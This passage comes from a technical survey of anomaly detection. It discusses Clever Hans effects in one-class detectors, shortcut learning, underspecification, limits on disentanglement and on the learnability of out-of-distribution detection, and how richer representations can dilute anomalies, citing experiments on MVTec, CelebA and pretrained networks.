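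The deep classifier had the highest AUROC on 13 of the 15 MVTec classes, with an average of 87.9%. The kernel density estimate and the autoencoder had similar averages, 63.6% and 63.1%, but their scores differed widely on some classes. On toothbrushes the density estimate scored 93.3% and the autoencoder 49.4%, and on screws they scored 36.9% and 77.9%. All three detectors did well on only a few tests, such as the striped digits from the first section and wood, where their scores were less even, ranging from 88.5% to 94.7%.

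To find the grounds for a score, the researchers traced it backwards through the detector's calculations to see how much each pixel contributed. They then measured the overlap between this map of contributions and the pixels marked as damaged, using cosine similarity, which is 0% when the two have no pixels in common and 100% when they are proportional. They call the AUROC minus this overlap the Clever Hans score. They list the three highest Clever Hans scores for each detector and collection, so we can calculate the overlap exactly for those cases and a minimum for some others.

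| Test | Detector | AUROC | Overlap with the marked damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped digits | Kernel density estimate | 100.0% | At least 69% |
| Striped digits | Autoencoder | 100.0% | At least 61% |
| Striped digits | Deep one-class classifier | 100.0% | 40% |
| Toothbrushes | Kernel density estimate | 93.3% | At least 39% |
| Toothbrushes | Deep one-class classifier | 96.4% | 20% |
| Wood | Kernel density estimate | 94.7% | 32% |
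| Wood | Autoencoder | 88.5% | 24% |

When stripes turned the whole border of a digit image from black to white, the deep classifier's score came only from the edges of the stripes and the places where they met the digit. On wood with small holes, most of the density estimate's score came from the grain. On a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder's score came from fine details around the outside. On an open zipper, the deep classifier's score came mostly from the line where the fabric meets the white background.

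Kauffmann and colleagues trace these differences to the structure of the detectors. For the kernel density estimate they give a short derivation. Its score is a soft minimum of the squared distances to the $N$ training images $x_j$,

$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma\|x-x_j\|^2},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how sharply the nearest images dominate. With thousands of pixels, a new image tends to be almost equally far from every training image. The exponentials are then nearly equal, the soft minimum turns into an average, and the score becomes

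$$o(x) \approx \|x-\bar{x}\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average training image. The average of many planks is a smooth brown blur, so the grain of any real plank counts as a deviation. The holes add a little more, which is enough to put most damaged planks above the intact ones.

The autoencoder goes wrong when it rebuilds undamaged parts of an image badly. A large, plain spot can be easier to rebuild than the fine pattern on an intact part of the bottle. The deep classifier's feature map is useful because it compresses some differences between images, but any of those differences could be the one that matters. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the effect comes mainly from the models, whereas in classifiers it usually comes from coincidences in the training data. More photographs of planks would therefore not fix the problem.

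The overlap figures need some caution because tracing contributions is an approximation, and it has to go through more layers in the deep classifier than in the other two. A low overlap also doesn't always mean that a detector responded for the wrong reason. The deep classifier's 40% reflects a response to the edges of the stripe, which are part of the damage. The wood and zipper examples are more worrying.

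They also tried averaging the three detectors' standardized scores. The combination had a lower AUROC on MVTec than the deep classifier alone but a smaller mismatch between score and grounds, and they rank it first on the two measures together. Someone who expects only the benchmark's defects would still do better with the deep classifier, so the argument for combining the detectors depends on future defects being different.

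### A better way of shrinking photographs

A more convincing test is to change the images and see which detectors fail. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues did this with five MVTec classes (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood) in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

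The detectors take photographs shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers first shrank them by keeping the nearest original pixel for each point of the smaller grid, which preserves grain. They then switched to an antialiasing method, which blends neighbouring pixels and gives a smoother image. A factory could make the same change by updating its software. Most of the detectors were versions of D2Neighbors, which measures the pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest training images. Another was PatchCore, which compares small patches using features from a pretrained network. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found. A perfect detector scores 1.

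| Detector | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers of differences | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences, with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Before the change, the first four detectors scored within 0.02 of each other. Afterwards their scores were up to 0.11 apart, and the three plain versions of D2Neighbors had changed order, with the best becoming the worst. The version with squared differences missed 4% of the defective items before the change and 26% after it, although the image quality had improved.

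Part of each score came from fine grain in the background. The amount depends on the power to which the distance raises each pixel difference. Suppose 10,000 background pixels each differ by 0.01 from the training image and 100 pixels in a crack each differ by 1. With absolute differences, the background and the crack each contribute 100. With squares, the background contributes 1 and the crack still contributes 100. With fourth powers, the background contributes almost nothing. Smoothing removes the grain, so every image's score falls, and many defective items drop below a threshold that was set on grainy images.

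F1 depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, so the factory might recover some of the loss by setting a new threshold. But it would first have to notice the problem. Scores fell for all images, so intact items would set off fewer alarms than before, and if the factory checked only intact items, the detector would seem to have improved.

To fix this, the researchers blurred every image before scoring it, which nearly removed the effect. Blurring makes sense only if fine grain never matters. That is a reasonable assumption for someone looking for broken toothbrushes, but the camera repair shop from the first section wants to detect this kind of grain.

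### Decision rules sorted by the tests they pass

Geirhos and colleagues describe such failures in general terms for models trained on labeled data. In their example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes can appear anywhere, because it learned to classify by position rather than shape.

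They sort decision rules into nested sets:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. An example is "call it a star if there is a white pixel", which fails because both shapes are white.
2. Rules that give the right answers on the training data. Some of these have merely fitted the training pictures and fail on new ones.
3. Rules that also give the right answers on a held-out test drawn from the same distribution. Here this includes sorting by shape, by position, and by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
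4. The intended rule, which also works on data from other distributions. Here it is sorting by shape.

A shortcut is a rule in the third set but not in the fourth. Exposing it requires a test arranged differently from the usual one. The researchers say a useful test of this kind must, among other things, have a well-defined intended solution. They reject white noise as a test for a network trained on photographs because it has no right answer.

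Which of the rules in the third set a network learns depends on its inductive bias. "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" traces this bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure. According to the paper, a convolutional network could not have learned the positions, because it processes every part of the image in the same way. Bigger datasets seldom remove the problem, because most large collections still contain coincidences that a network can use. In one-class learning, the choice of training task also affects the bias, as the rotation experiments in the previous section showed.

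### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

In the star example, a coincidence in the data favours the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural, meaning that the unwanted feature improves accuracy on the usual test. For example, a skin cancer classifier was more accurate because it used the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions as a sign of cancer. Any network trained on the same pictures should then learn to use the marks too. In an underspecified failure, good and bad rules do equally well on the usual test, and which one the network learns depends on arbitrary details of training.

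To tell the two apart, they trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. They then tested all the copies on ordinary held-out photographs and on photographs with artificial damage at its strongest setting.

| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
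| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

Two copies with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs can easily differ by five points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on the ordinary test did not predict accuracy on the damaged photographs. More training data did not remove these differences. Among thirty copies of a larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the ordinary test and 1.9 points on photographs with reduced contrast.

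The spread is small compared with the drop from 75.9% to 19.7%, which all the copies share, so the seed can't explain most of the weakness on pixelated photographs. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed produces only a few of the models that would fit the data.

One of their simpler examples shows the same problem without a neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If infections grow by 0.2 a day, then $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ fit equally well, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. Epidemiologists choose between such values using outside information,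 such as how long patients shed the virus.

### What held-out normal data can check

Both accounts start with a learner that has labels, and both rely heavily on those labels. To see how much, we can remove the moons from the example. A one-class learner is now trained only on stars, at the top right or bottom left, and has to flag anything abnormal. The table shows how five possible detectors respond to new pictures.

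| Detector accepts | New star in a usual position | Moon in a star's usual position | Star at the top left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Anything at the top right or bottom left | Accepted | Accepted | Flagged |
| Any star | Accepted | Flagged | Accepted |
| Only stars at the top right or bottom left | Accepted | Flagged | Flagged |
| Only exact copies of the training pictures | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

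Testing on held-out stars rules out only the last detector, which has memorised its examples. Training on labelled moons as well would also have ruled out the detector that accepts everything, because the learner would have had to use some feature that differs between stars and moons. That feature could still have been either shape or position. A one-class learner doesn't have to find such a feature, so the only rules in Geirhos and colleagues' scheme that fail the usual test are those that raise too many false alarms.

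The experiment with the fifty networks can't be carried over unchanged either. All the copies reach 75.9% on ImageNet, which is informative because a network has to learn a great deal to sort photographs into a thousand classes. One-class detectors can learn almost nothing and still have matching scores on held-out normal data, because the threshold alone fixes the false-alarm rate. Even a program that flags 5% of inputs at random can match the best detector's false-alarm rate.

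Researchers can match detectors by AUROC instead, as in the digit and factory experiments, but they need anomalies to compute it. Detectors with similar AUROCs on those anomalies may still differ on any others. Kauffmann and colleagues' results show that the problem is underspecified, because all three of their designs are reasonable ways to learn from intact products, and the intact products give no basis for choosing among them. The results don't show that any single training procedure is underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because the detectors differ in design and not just in seed.

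### Whether "shortcut" is the right word

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) includes Clever Hans behaviour in anomaly detection under its definition of a shortcut. That is reasonable for the planks and zippers, since the people who marked the defects had stated what the detector should respond to. But the marks were not used in training. The detector was trained on photographs of intact wood, which give it no reason to treat holes as more important than unusual grain. A furniture maker who wants matching boards might care mostly about the grain, and for that buyer the density estimate has the right grounds.

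The same is arguably true of classifiers, though their labels convey part of the intention. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder" and that the network could not have inferred it from the training pictures. But someone who sorts pictures into "star" and "moon" has indicated that the difference between the two groups matters, and most people can guess that the shapes are meant. A folder of stars gives no such hint, and as with the cat photographs in the first section, the same detector could take a shortcut for one user and work as intended for another.

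So "shortcut" describes a detector in relation to a user, and the word fits once the user has said what should raise an alarm. "Underspecification" is the better general term because it presupposes no intended rule, so it applies to a one-class learner even before then. To fix a shortcut, the builder tries to remove a particular bad feature, as the blur removed the grain, but to fix underspecification, somebody first has to decide which features are bad.

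### Recovering the factors behind the data

Perhaps a learner could at least sort out the ways normal examples vary and let the user choose among them. Photographs of a washer might vary in brightness and in the washer's size. If the learner could find these two factors by itself, the user would only have to say "ignore brightness". A representation is called disentangled when each of its numbers follows a single factor.

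Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a learner cannot identify the separate factors behind its data without further assumptions. If the data come from two or more factors that vary independently, and the learner sees only the data and doesn't know how the factors produce them, then infinitely many other sets of factors have the same distribution and can produce the same data, but with every new factor depending on all the old ones. The learner cannot tell these sets apart, however many examples it gets.

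The simplest case is a rotation. Let the brightness $b$ and the size $s$ of the washers follow independent standard Gaussians, and define

$$u = \frac{b+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b-s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These are also independent standard Gaussians, and $b$ and $s$ can be recovered from them, so a model that uses $u$ and $v$ describes the photographs just as well. Suppose the user sets the detector to ignore the first factor and flag the second when it lies outside ±1.96. A washer of average size in a very bright photograph ($b = 3$, $s = 0$) passes with the true factors but sets off an alarm with the mixed ones, where $v$ is 2.12. A washer that is far too big in a bright photograph ($b = 2.5$, $s = 2.5$) sets off an alarm with the true factors but passes with the mixed ones, where $v$ is 0. Both detectors flag 5% of normal washers.

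The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real photographs have structure that a well-chosen model might exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the model must contain assumptions that suit the data. To test whether existing methods contain such assumptions, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings of each, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset. The methods may sometimes find the right factors, but a user with unlabelled data can't tell when this has happened.

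### Conditions for learning to detect anomalies

The other impossibility result concerns detection itself. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a learner trained only on normal data is guaranteed to learn to detect anomalies. The paper extends their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. Their learner may also have to sort the normal data into classes. If there is only one class, it is a one-class learner.

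They define learnability for a given collection of situations, each consisting of a distribution of normal data and a distribution of anomalies, and a given set of rules from which the learner can choose. Detection is learnable if a single training procedure works in every situation. As the number of normal examples grows, the procedure's average error, counting both false alarms and misses, must approach the lowest error that any rule in the set can reach, and the same rate of improvement must hold for all the situations.

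If the collection contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the rules divide inputs into normal and anomalous in the same way. This is because normal and anomalous inputs can overlap. Suppose a slightly faulty pump in the factory from the second section produces readings that also occur on normal days. The best rule accepts these readings if the fault is rare and flags them if it is common. The normal data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which rule is best.

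We might hope to avoid this by assuming that normal inputs and anomalies never coincide. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

- For every input, the repertoire contains some rule that flags it.
- The repertoire has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. This means that there is a limit to how many inputs its rules can divide into normal and anomalous in every possible way.
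- There is no limit to the number of inputs that a rule can accept.

Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension, which implies that classifiers can learn from enough examples. When a detector is trained only on normal data, this limited flexibility is a problem. The anomalies might all be copies of a single picture, which could be any picture that normal data never contain. The learner therefore needs rules that can follow the boundary of any normal class exactly, and a network with finite VC dimension can't represent all of them.

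If the number of possible inputs is finite, a one-class learner can succeed, but essentially only if the rules it can choose from include every rule except the one that flags everything. It can then use a detector that accepts exactly the inputs it has seen and flags all others. This detector never misses an anomaly, because no input is both normal and anomalous, and its false alarms nearly disappear once it has seen almost all the normal inputs. But there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the detector could need a comparable number of examples to keep false alarms low for every conceivable normal class. Until then it behaves like the memorising detector from the table of stars, which flags every new cat.

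Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results when detectors are measured by AUROC instead of error, so the problem does not come from having to set a threshold.

They also describe when detection is learnable. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of normal data and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if a condition they call compatibility holds. For each normal distribution, there must be a single rule that is nearly the best at accepting it and also nearly the best at catching every kind of anomaly in the collection. Whether this holds depends on which anomalies someone chooses to allow. They study one restriction in which a half-and-half mixture of normal data and anomalies must have a density, relative to a reference measure, that stays between two fixed limits. The theory therefore relies on a yardstick, as the factory example did, and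 this restriction excludes anomalies that all sit on a single point.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the requirement that a detector improve at the same rate in all situations. Several of the negative results then become positive, but some remain. Detection can be unlearnable even under this weaker requirement when normal inputs and anomalies never overlap.

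These worst-case results don't contradict the AUROCs above 90% in the previous section. The researchers there chose training tasks and pretrained features that suited the anomalies, whereas the theorems apply to a learner that must handle any kind of anomaly. Fang and colleagues conclude that, in practice, we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and that different settings need different detectors.

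## The same faces and cars under different definitions

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue in *No Free Lunch* that a detector cannot catch every kind of anomaly by using a representation that records every property anyone might care about, because each added property makes the detector less sensitive to the others. On this argument, a network that registers a person's identity, expression, hair colour and glasses is worse at detecting unusual glasses than one that registers only glasses. Part of their evidence comes from experiments that reuse the same photographs and change only which property counts as anomalous.

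### Eight measurements of a patient

Reiss and colleagues first used the Pima dataset, a medical table that records whether each patient has diabetes, along with eight attributes including glucose, insulin, age and number of pregnancies. They trained a nearest-neighbour detector on healthy patients only and tested it on new patients, with the diabetics as anomalies. They began with one attribute and added the others one at a time. The AUROC rose up to four attributes, then fell with each one added after that.

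However, the researchers added the attributes in order of relevance to diabetes, and nobody can work out that order from healthy patients alone. A one-class learner therefore couldn't determine which four to keep, or that it should stop at four. A doctor screening the same people for another disease might need a different four. If the researchers ranked the attributes using the patients they tested on, the peak is also somewhat inflated.

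A cleaner test, in which the order of the attributes doesn't matter, adds columns of pure noise. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) describes how the creators of ADBench, the collection of datasets discussed in the section on CIFAR-10, added such columns to their tables without changing the labels. Unsupervised detectors lost up to about 10% of their AUROC when there were half as many noise columns as original ones.

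### Why one unusual attribute gets lost

Reiss and colleagues give the example of an explorer who wants to rank the stones in a mine from most to least unusual. One stone is the largest, another the hardest and a third the softest. The more attributes the explorer considers, the less any one of them can raise a stone's rank.

Their theorem makes this precise for a simple case. Every input has $d$ attributes. In normal inputs these are independent standard Gaussians. In anomalies the first attribute is shifted by $\Delta$, and all the others are normal. The density of normal data falls as the squared length

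$$S = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2$$

grows, so a detector that knows the density perfectly flags an input when $S$ is above a threshold.

For a normal input, each $x_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2, so $S$ has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. For an anomaly, the first attribute is $z + \Delta$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian. Its square is $z^2 + 2\Delta z + \Delta^2$, with mean $1 + \Delta^2$ and variance $2 + 4\Delta^2$, so $S$ has mean $d + \Delta^2$ and variance $2d + 4\Delta^2$. (One line of the paper's proof gives this mean as $2d + \Delta^2$. That is a slip, and the integral that follows uses the right value.)

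With many attributes, $S$ is a sum of many independent terms and therefore roughly Gaussian. If the threshold is $d + y\sqrt{2d}$, the false-alarm rate is about $1 - \Phi(y)$ for any large $d$. The share of anomalies detected is about

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{y\sqrt{2d} - \Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d + 4\Delta^2}}\right).$$

As $d$ grows, the fraction approaches $y - \Delta^2/\sqrt{2d}$. The detection rate therefore exceeds the false-alarm rate by about

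$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\,\varphi(y),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The anomaly adds the same $\Delta^2$ to $S$ however many attributes there are, but the random spread of $S$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$. With a hundred times as many attributes, the detector's advantage over random guessing is a tenth as large, and in the limit it vanishes.

The table gives the detection rates for a shift of three standard deviations and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The rates come from the exact distribution of $S$, which is noncentral chi-squared, not the Gaussian approximation.

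| Attributes | Threshold for $S$ | Average $S$ of an anomaly | Anomalies detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 10 | 85% |
| 10 | 18.3 | 19 | 49% |
| 100 | 124.3 | 109 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1,074.7 | 1,009 | 7.5% |

With 1,000 attributes, the detector does little better than one that flags 5% of inputs at random. It would catch 85% again only if the one unusual attribute were about 11 standard deviations from normal.

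Better estimation can't help, because the detector already has the true density. Rescaling with the Mahalanobis distance, which some researchers had hoped would limit the problem, can't help either. It divides each direction by its spread in the normal data, and in the toy model every attribute already has the same spread.

How well the theorem applies to real detectors depends on two of its assumptions. One is that the anomaly stays the same size while the representation grows. Because the cloud of normal data is round, only the total length of the shift matters, not how it is divided among the attributes. If every new attribute also shifts a little, the total grows. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a shift of 0.3 in every attribute is detected 6% of the time with one attribute and 62% of the time with 1,000. A new kind of object probably changes many features of an image at once, in which case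 a richer representation should make it easier to find.

The other assumption is how the detector scores an input. It could instead flag an input when its most extreme attribute passes a threshold. These are the detection rates for the two scores with 1,000 attributes, again with 5% false alarms.

| Anomaly | Score is the squared length | Score is the most extreme attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 3 in one attribute | 7.5% | 19% |
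| Shift of 5 in one attribute | 14% | 84% |
| Shift of 0.3 in every attribute | 62% | 9% |

So the dilution is much milder for a detector that looks for one extreme attribute, but that detector misses anomalies spread thinly over many attributes. It also needs each number in the representation to stand for one attribute. Networks usually mix attributes across their features, and the result of Locatello and colleagues in the previous section means that normal data alone isn't enough to learn how to separate them. Reiss and colleagues limit their claim to density estimation, on the grounds that density methods typically perform better, and leave autoencoders and other methods to future work.

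### Identity and expression

The image experiments used three collections. Cars3D has 17,568 pictures of car models seen from different heights and directions. The Radboud Faces Database (RaFD) has 8,040 photographs of people showing various emotions, with their heads at various angles. CelebA has photographs of celebrities with labelled attributes, of which the researchers used hair colour, hair style and beard style.

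In the main experiment, one value of one attribute is normal and all its other values are anomalous. For identity, the normal data are photographs of one person, and photographs of anyone else are anomalies. For expression, the normal data might be all the happy faces, whoever they belong to, and an angry face is an anomaly. The researchers did this for three values of each attribute and averaged the results.

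They scored each new image by its distance to the ten nearest normal images, using features from several networks. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the same features. The probe is a classifier that learns a weight for each feature from labelled normal and anomalous images. The table gives the AUROC for two of the networks, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet's labels and a larger ResNet-50 trained without labels using DINO.

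| What makes an image anomalous | ImageNet features, nearest neighbours | ImageNet features, linear probe | DINO features, nearest neighbours | DINO features, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: height of view | 79.5% | 88.6% | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| Car: direction of view | 89.2% | 98.0% | 91.1% | 97.3% |
| Car: model | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| RaFD face: head angle | 98.2% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
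| RaFD face: identity | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| RaFD face: expression | 57.2% | 82.3% | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| CelebA: hair colour | 56.9% | 84.5% | 58.5% | 87.1% |
| CelebA: hair style | 54.4% | 81.6% | 55.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA: beard style | 57.6% | 91.5% | 60.6% | 94.2% |

With the same faces, features and scoring rule, the AUROC is 98.2% when anomalies are defined by who is in the picture and 57.2% when they are defined by expression. The same detector could therefore suit a security guard but not a psychologist studying expressions. The features that help it detect a different person also make a different expression harder to detect, because a change of person alters an image's features much more than a change of expression does.

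The linear probe reaches 82.3% on expression, so the features contain a good deal of information about it that nearest-neighbour scoring doesn't use. Reiss and colleagues call a representation sufficient if it includes the attributes that separate the anomalies from the normal data, and over-expressive if it includes many that don't. Adding attributes makes a representation more likely to be sufficient and, past some point, more over-expressive. A representation can be both insufficient and over-expressive. When Reiss and colleagues trained Tack and colleagues' contrastive method on the faces from scratch, even the probe reached only 66.0% on expression, so much of the information was missing.

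The gap between the two scores is good evidence that unguided distance leaves some information unused, but weaker evidence for the theorem. A probe that has seen anomalies learns which direction they lie in as well as which attribute matters. In the toy model with $\Delta = 3$, knowing the direction raises detection from 85% to 91% even when there is only one attribute, so some gap would exist without any dilution. The probe is also not a strict upper limit. On car models, nearest neighbours scored 91.7% with the contrastive method's features, and the probe only 86.5%.

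The toy model would need only about twenty equally noisy attributes to reproduce the gap on expression. The representation has several hundred numbers, though many of them are presumably correlated.

The table doesn't show the eventual drop in performance that the theorem predicts as representations get richer. With nearest neighbours, the DINO features, which come from the bigger network, did better than the ImageNet features on eight of the nine attributes. But the two networks were also trained differently, so this comparison can't show whether the prediction holds.

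### Labelling the wrong attribute

A user who knows which attribute matters can tell the detector without supplying any anomalies. Reiss and colleagues reversed the earlier arrangement, so that one value of the attribute was anomalous and all the others were normal. They labelled each normal image with its value of the attribute, trained a pretrained network further to predict that label, and scored new images by nearest neighbours as before. A network trained to tell many car models apart should place an unfamiliar model away from all of them.

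They also tried labelling the wrong attribute. For instance, the network might learn to classify cars by viewing direction when the anomaly is a new car model.

| Attribute that matters | No labels | Labels for that attribute | Labels for another attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: height of view | 58.5% | 69.1% | 55.6% (direction) |
| Car: direction of view | 82.4% | 84.1% | 70.3% (model) |
| Car: model | 87.9% | 96.8% | 67.1% (direction) |
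| RaFD face: head angle | 97.7% | 100% | 99.8% (expression) |
| RaFD face: identity | 97.5% | 99.9% | 72.8% (head angle) |
| RaFD face: expression | 54.7% | 70.8% | 55.3% (identity) |
| CelebA: hair colour | 50.1% | 58.6% | 54.2% (beard style) |
| CelebA: hair style | 51.4% | 55.5% | 52.4% (hair colour) |
| CelebA: beard style | 61.0% | 71.7% | 64.9% (hair style) |

For car models, labelling the direction instead of the model lowered the AUROC from 96.8% to 67.1%, about 21 points below the result with no labels. Wrong labels hurt identity detection in the same way. Where the unguided detector was already near chance, as with expression and hair, the wrong labels did no harm, and for some reason they helped a little on CelebA. Labelling the right attribute helped everywhere, but the hair results stayed below 60%, so naming the attribute doesn't guarantee a usable detector.

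Reiss and colleagues say the losses occur because wrong guidance makes the representation insufficient. Their probe results suggest a milder problem, in which the information survives training but counts for less in the distance between images. A linear probe on the features of the network trained to name the direction could still recognise an unfamiliar car model with an AUROC of 98.0%, and after training with the wrong labels for identity, the probe scored 100%. Somebody who discovers the mistake could therefore probably correct the scoring without retraining the network.

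In their view, nearly every successful detector uses some form of guidance, including the contrastive and pretrained detectors from the section on CIFAR-10. Removing attributes that the user has named as irrelevant also counts as guidance, and so does outlier exposure, where the detector can learn from auxiliary examples which features to ignore.

### Larger networks

The networks in these experiments were small and are now old. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (Yun, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions so that a picture and its description get similar features. The normal data were CelebA photographs of blond people without glasses. In one test, a photograph was anomalous if the person wore glasses, whatever their hair colour. In another, it was anomalous if the person wasn't blond, with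 or without glasses.

Nearest neighbours scored 83.0% on glasses and 83.3% on hair colour, while a linear probe trained with anomalies scored 99.7% and 98.2%. The absence of dark hair from the glasses detector's training data seems to explain little of the gap. Adding photographs of people without glasses and with other hair colours to the normal data raised the detector's score only to 85.3%.

They also compared eleven networks from five families. The table gives the nearest-neighbour AUROC for the smallest and largest network in each family. The digit test trains on red digits from 0 to 4 and treats digits from 5 to 9 of any colour as anomalies. The bird test trains on waterbirds in front of water and treats land birds against any background as anomalies.

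| Family | New digits | Land birds | Hair colour | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT) | 92.4% → 89.8% | 82.3% → 85.9% | 83.3% → 83.7% | 83.0% → 75.0% |
| CLIP (ConvNeXt) | 84.2% → 87.5% | 79.7% → 85.9% | 89.7% → 88.0% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| EVA02 | 66.7% → 73.1% | 86.0% → 88.7% | 88.3% → 86.0% | 76.2% → 75.5% |
| SigLIP | 86.1% → 82.3% | 83.6% → 79.2% | 85.4% → 83.4% | 75.8% → 70.0% |
| CoCa | 85.4% → 89.4% | 76.0% → 84.8% | 90.4% → 89.2% | 79.6% → 78.1% |

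In four of the five families, the larger network was worse at detecting glasses, and in four it was worse at detecting hair colour. For birds it was better in four. So a larger network doesn't always dilute the anomaly or always improve detection. The pattern may be closer to the two kinds of anomaly in the toy model, with a different kind of bird changing many features and a pair of glasses only a few, but Yun and colleagues didn't measure how many features each change affects. Many of the differences are also only a point or two. When they told the detector in words to attend to glasses, all eleven networks reached at least 97.4%, so even the networks that did worst had encoded the information.

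The strongest evidence for simply using better networks comes from factory inspection. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) compares many pretrained networks on the MVTec photographs of products. Networks whose features let a linear classifier sort ImageNet more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better ($R^2 = 0.91$), and the paper recommends ImageNet accuracy as a guide for choosing a network. Nearly all the networks scored above 98% within this method, though, so the correlation mostly reflects differences among detectors that already work. Most visible departures from an intact product in MVTec are defects, so a user who wanted the detector to overlook some of them would need a different test.

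De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, measured more directly how much irrelevant features harm detection with a recent network. They ran the patch-based detector PatchCore on features from DINOv3, a much larger successor to DINO, for 40 categories of inspection images. They took the difference between each patch and its nearest normal patch, then split it into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of a few learned features. A language model that also takes images as input labelled each feature, based on examples, as a sign of an anomaly, a distraction or unclear.

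Deleting the distracting features raised the average AUROC from 87.2% to 88.1%. Also amplifying the features labelled as anomalies raised it to 88.6%, whereas making the same edits to randomly chosen features lowered it to about 85%. So irrelevant features hurt detection somewhat even in a current network, but removing them here gains about one point, compared with the 25-point gap between nearest neighbours and the probe on facial expressions. The gain may be small because the labels are imperfect. It may also be small because defects in these images are often local, and PatchCore already compares small patches, which excludes most of the irrelevant variation elsewhere in the image.

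Their linear probe did worse than the detector, at 78.7%. It had a median of only 20 labelled calibration images per category, plus the normal training images, and it used features averaged over the whole image, which nearly erases a small scratch. The large gaps Reiss and colleagues found therefore depend on having plenty of labelled anomalies of the right kind, which users of one-class learners usually lack.

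### Long beaks and the strangest photograph

Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, extends the argument to a forecast about foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. Detectors built on them already had little room to improve on one-class CIFAR-10, and in language processing a single model matched or beat specialised ones on most benchmarks. One might expect a single model to do the same in anomaly detection.

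Hoshen's counterexample is a collection of bird photographs that vary in species, pose and background, with some added photographs of birds with unusually long beaks. Suppose a perfect foundation model can supply any representation on request. The best one for this task contains only beak length. But the user doesn't know beforehand that beaks will matter, so the request has to cover many attributes, and the differences in beak length are lost among the others. Hoshen concludes that a successful detector must choose the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one, and that no single representation from a foundation model fits every anomaly detection task.

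The conclusion about representations seems right for a fixed list of features compared by plain distance, but it doesn't imply that each task needs its own foundation model. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, one unchanged network worked for both glasses and hair colour once the user had named the attribute. The same network could have worked for a user who cared about something else.

A learner with only normal data cannot apply this principle, because it cannot tell whether a smaller set of attributes still includes the anomalous one. Hoshen's remedy is to use prior knowledge about the task. For security cameras, he and Reiss assumed that anomalies would be unusual kinds of object, unusual speeds or unusual body poses. They measured only these three attributes, scored them with standard density methods, and reported the best results on the three most popular benchmarks. Hoshen says the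 benchmarks informed this choice, so part of the success comes from knowing which kinds of anomaly would be tested. Detecting smoke, for example, would require measuring different attributes.

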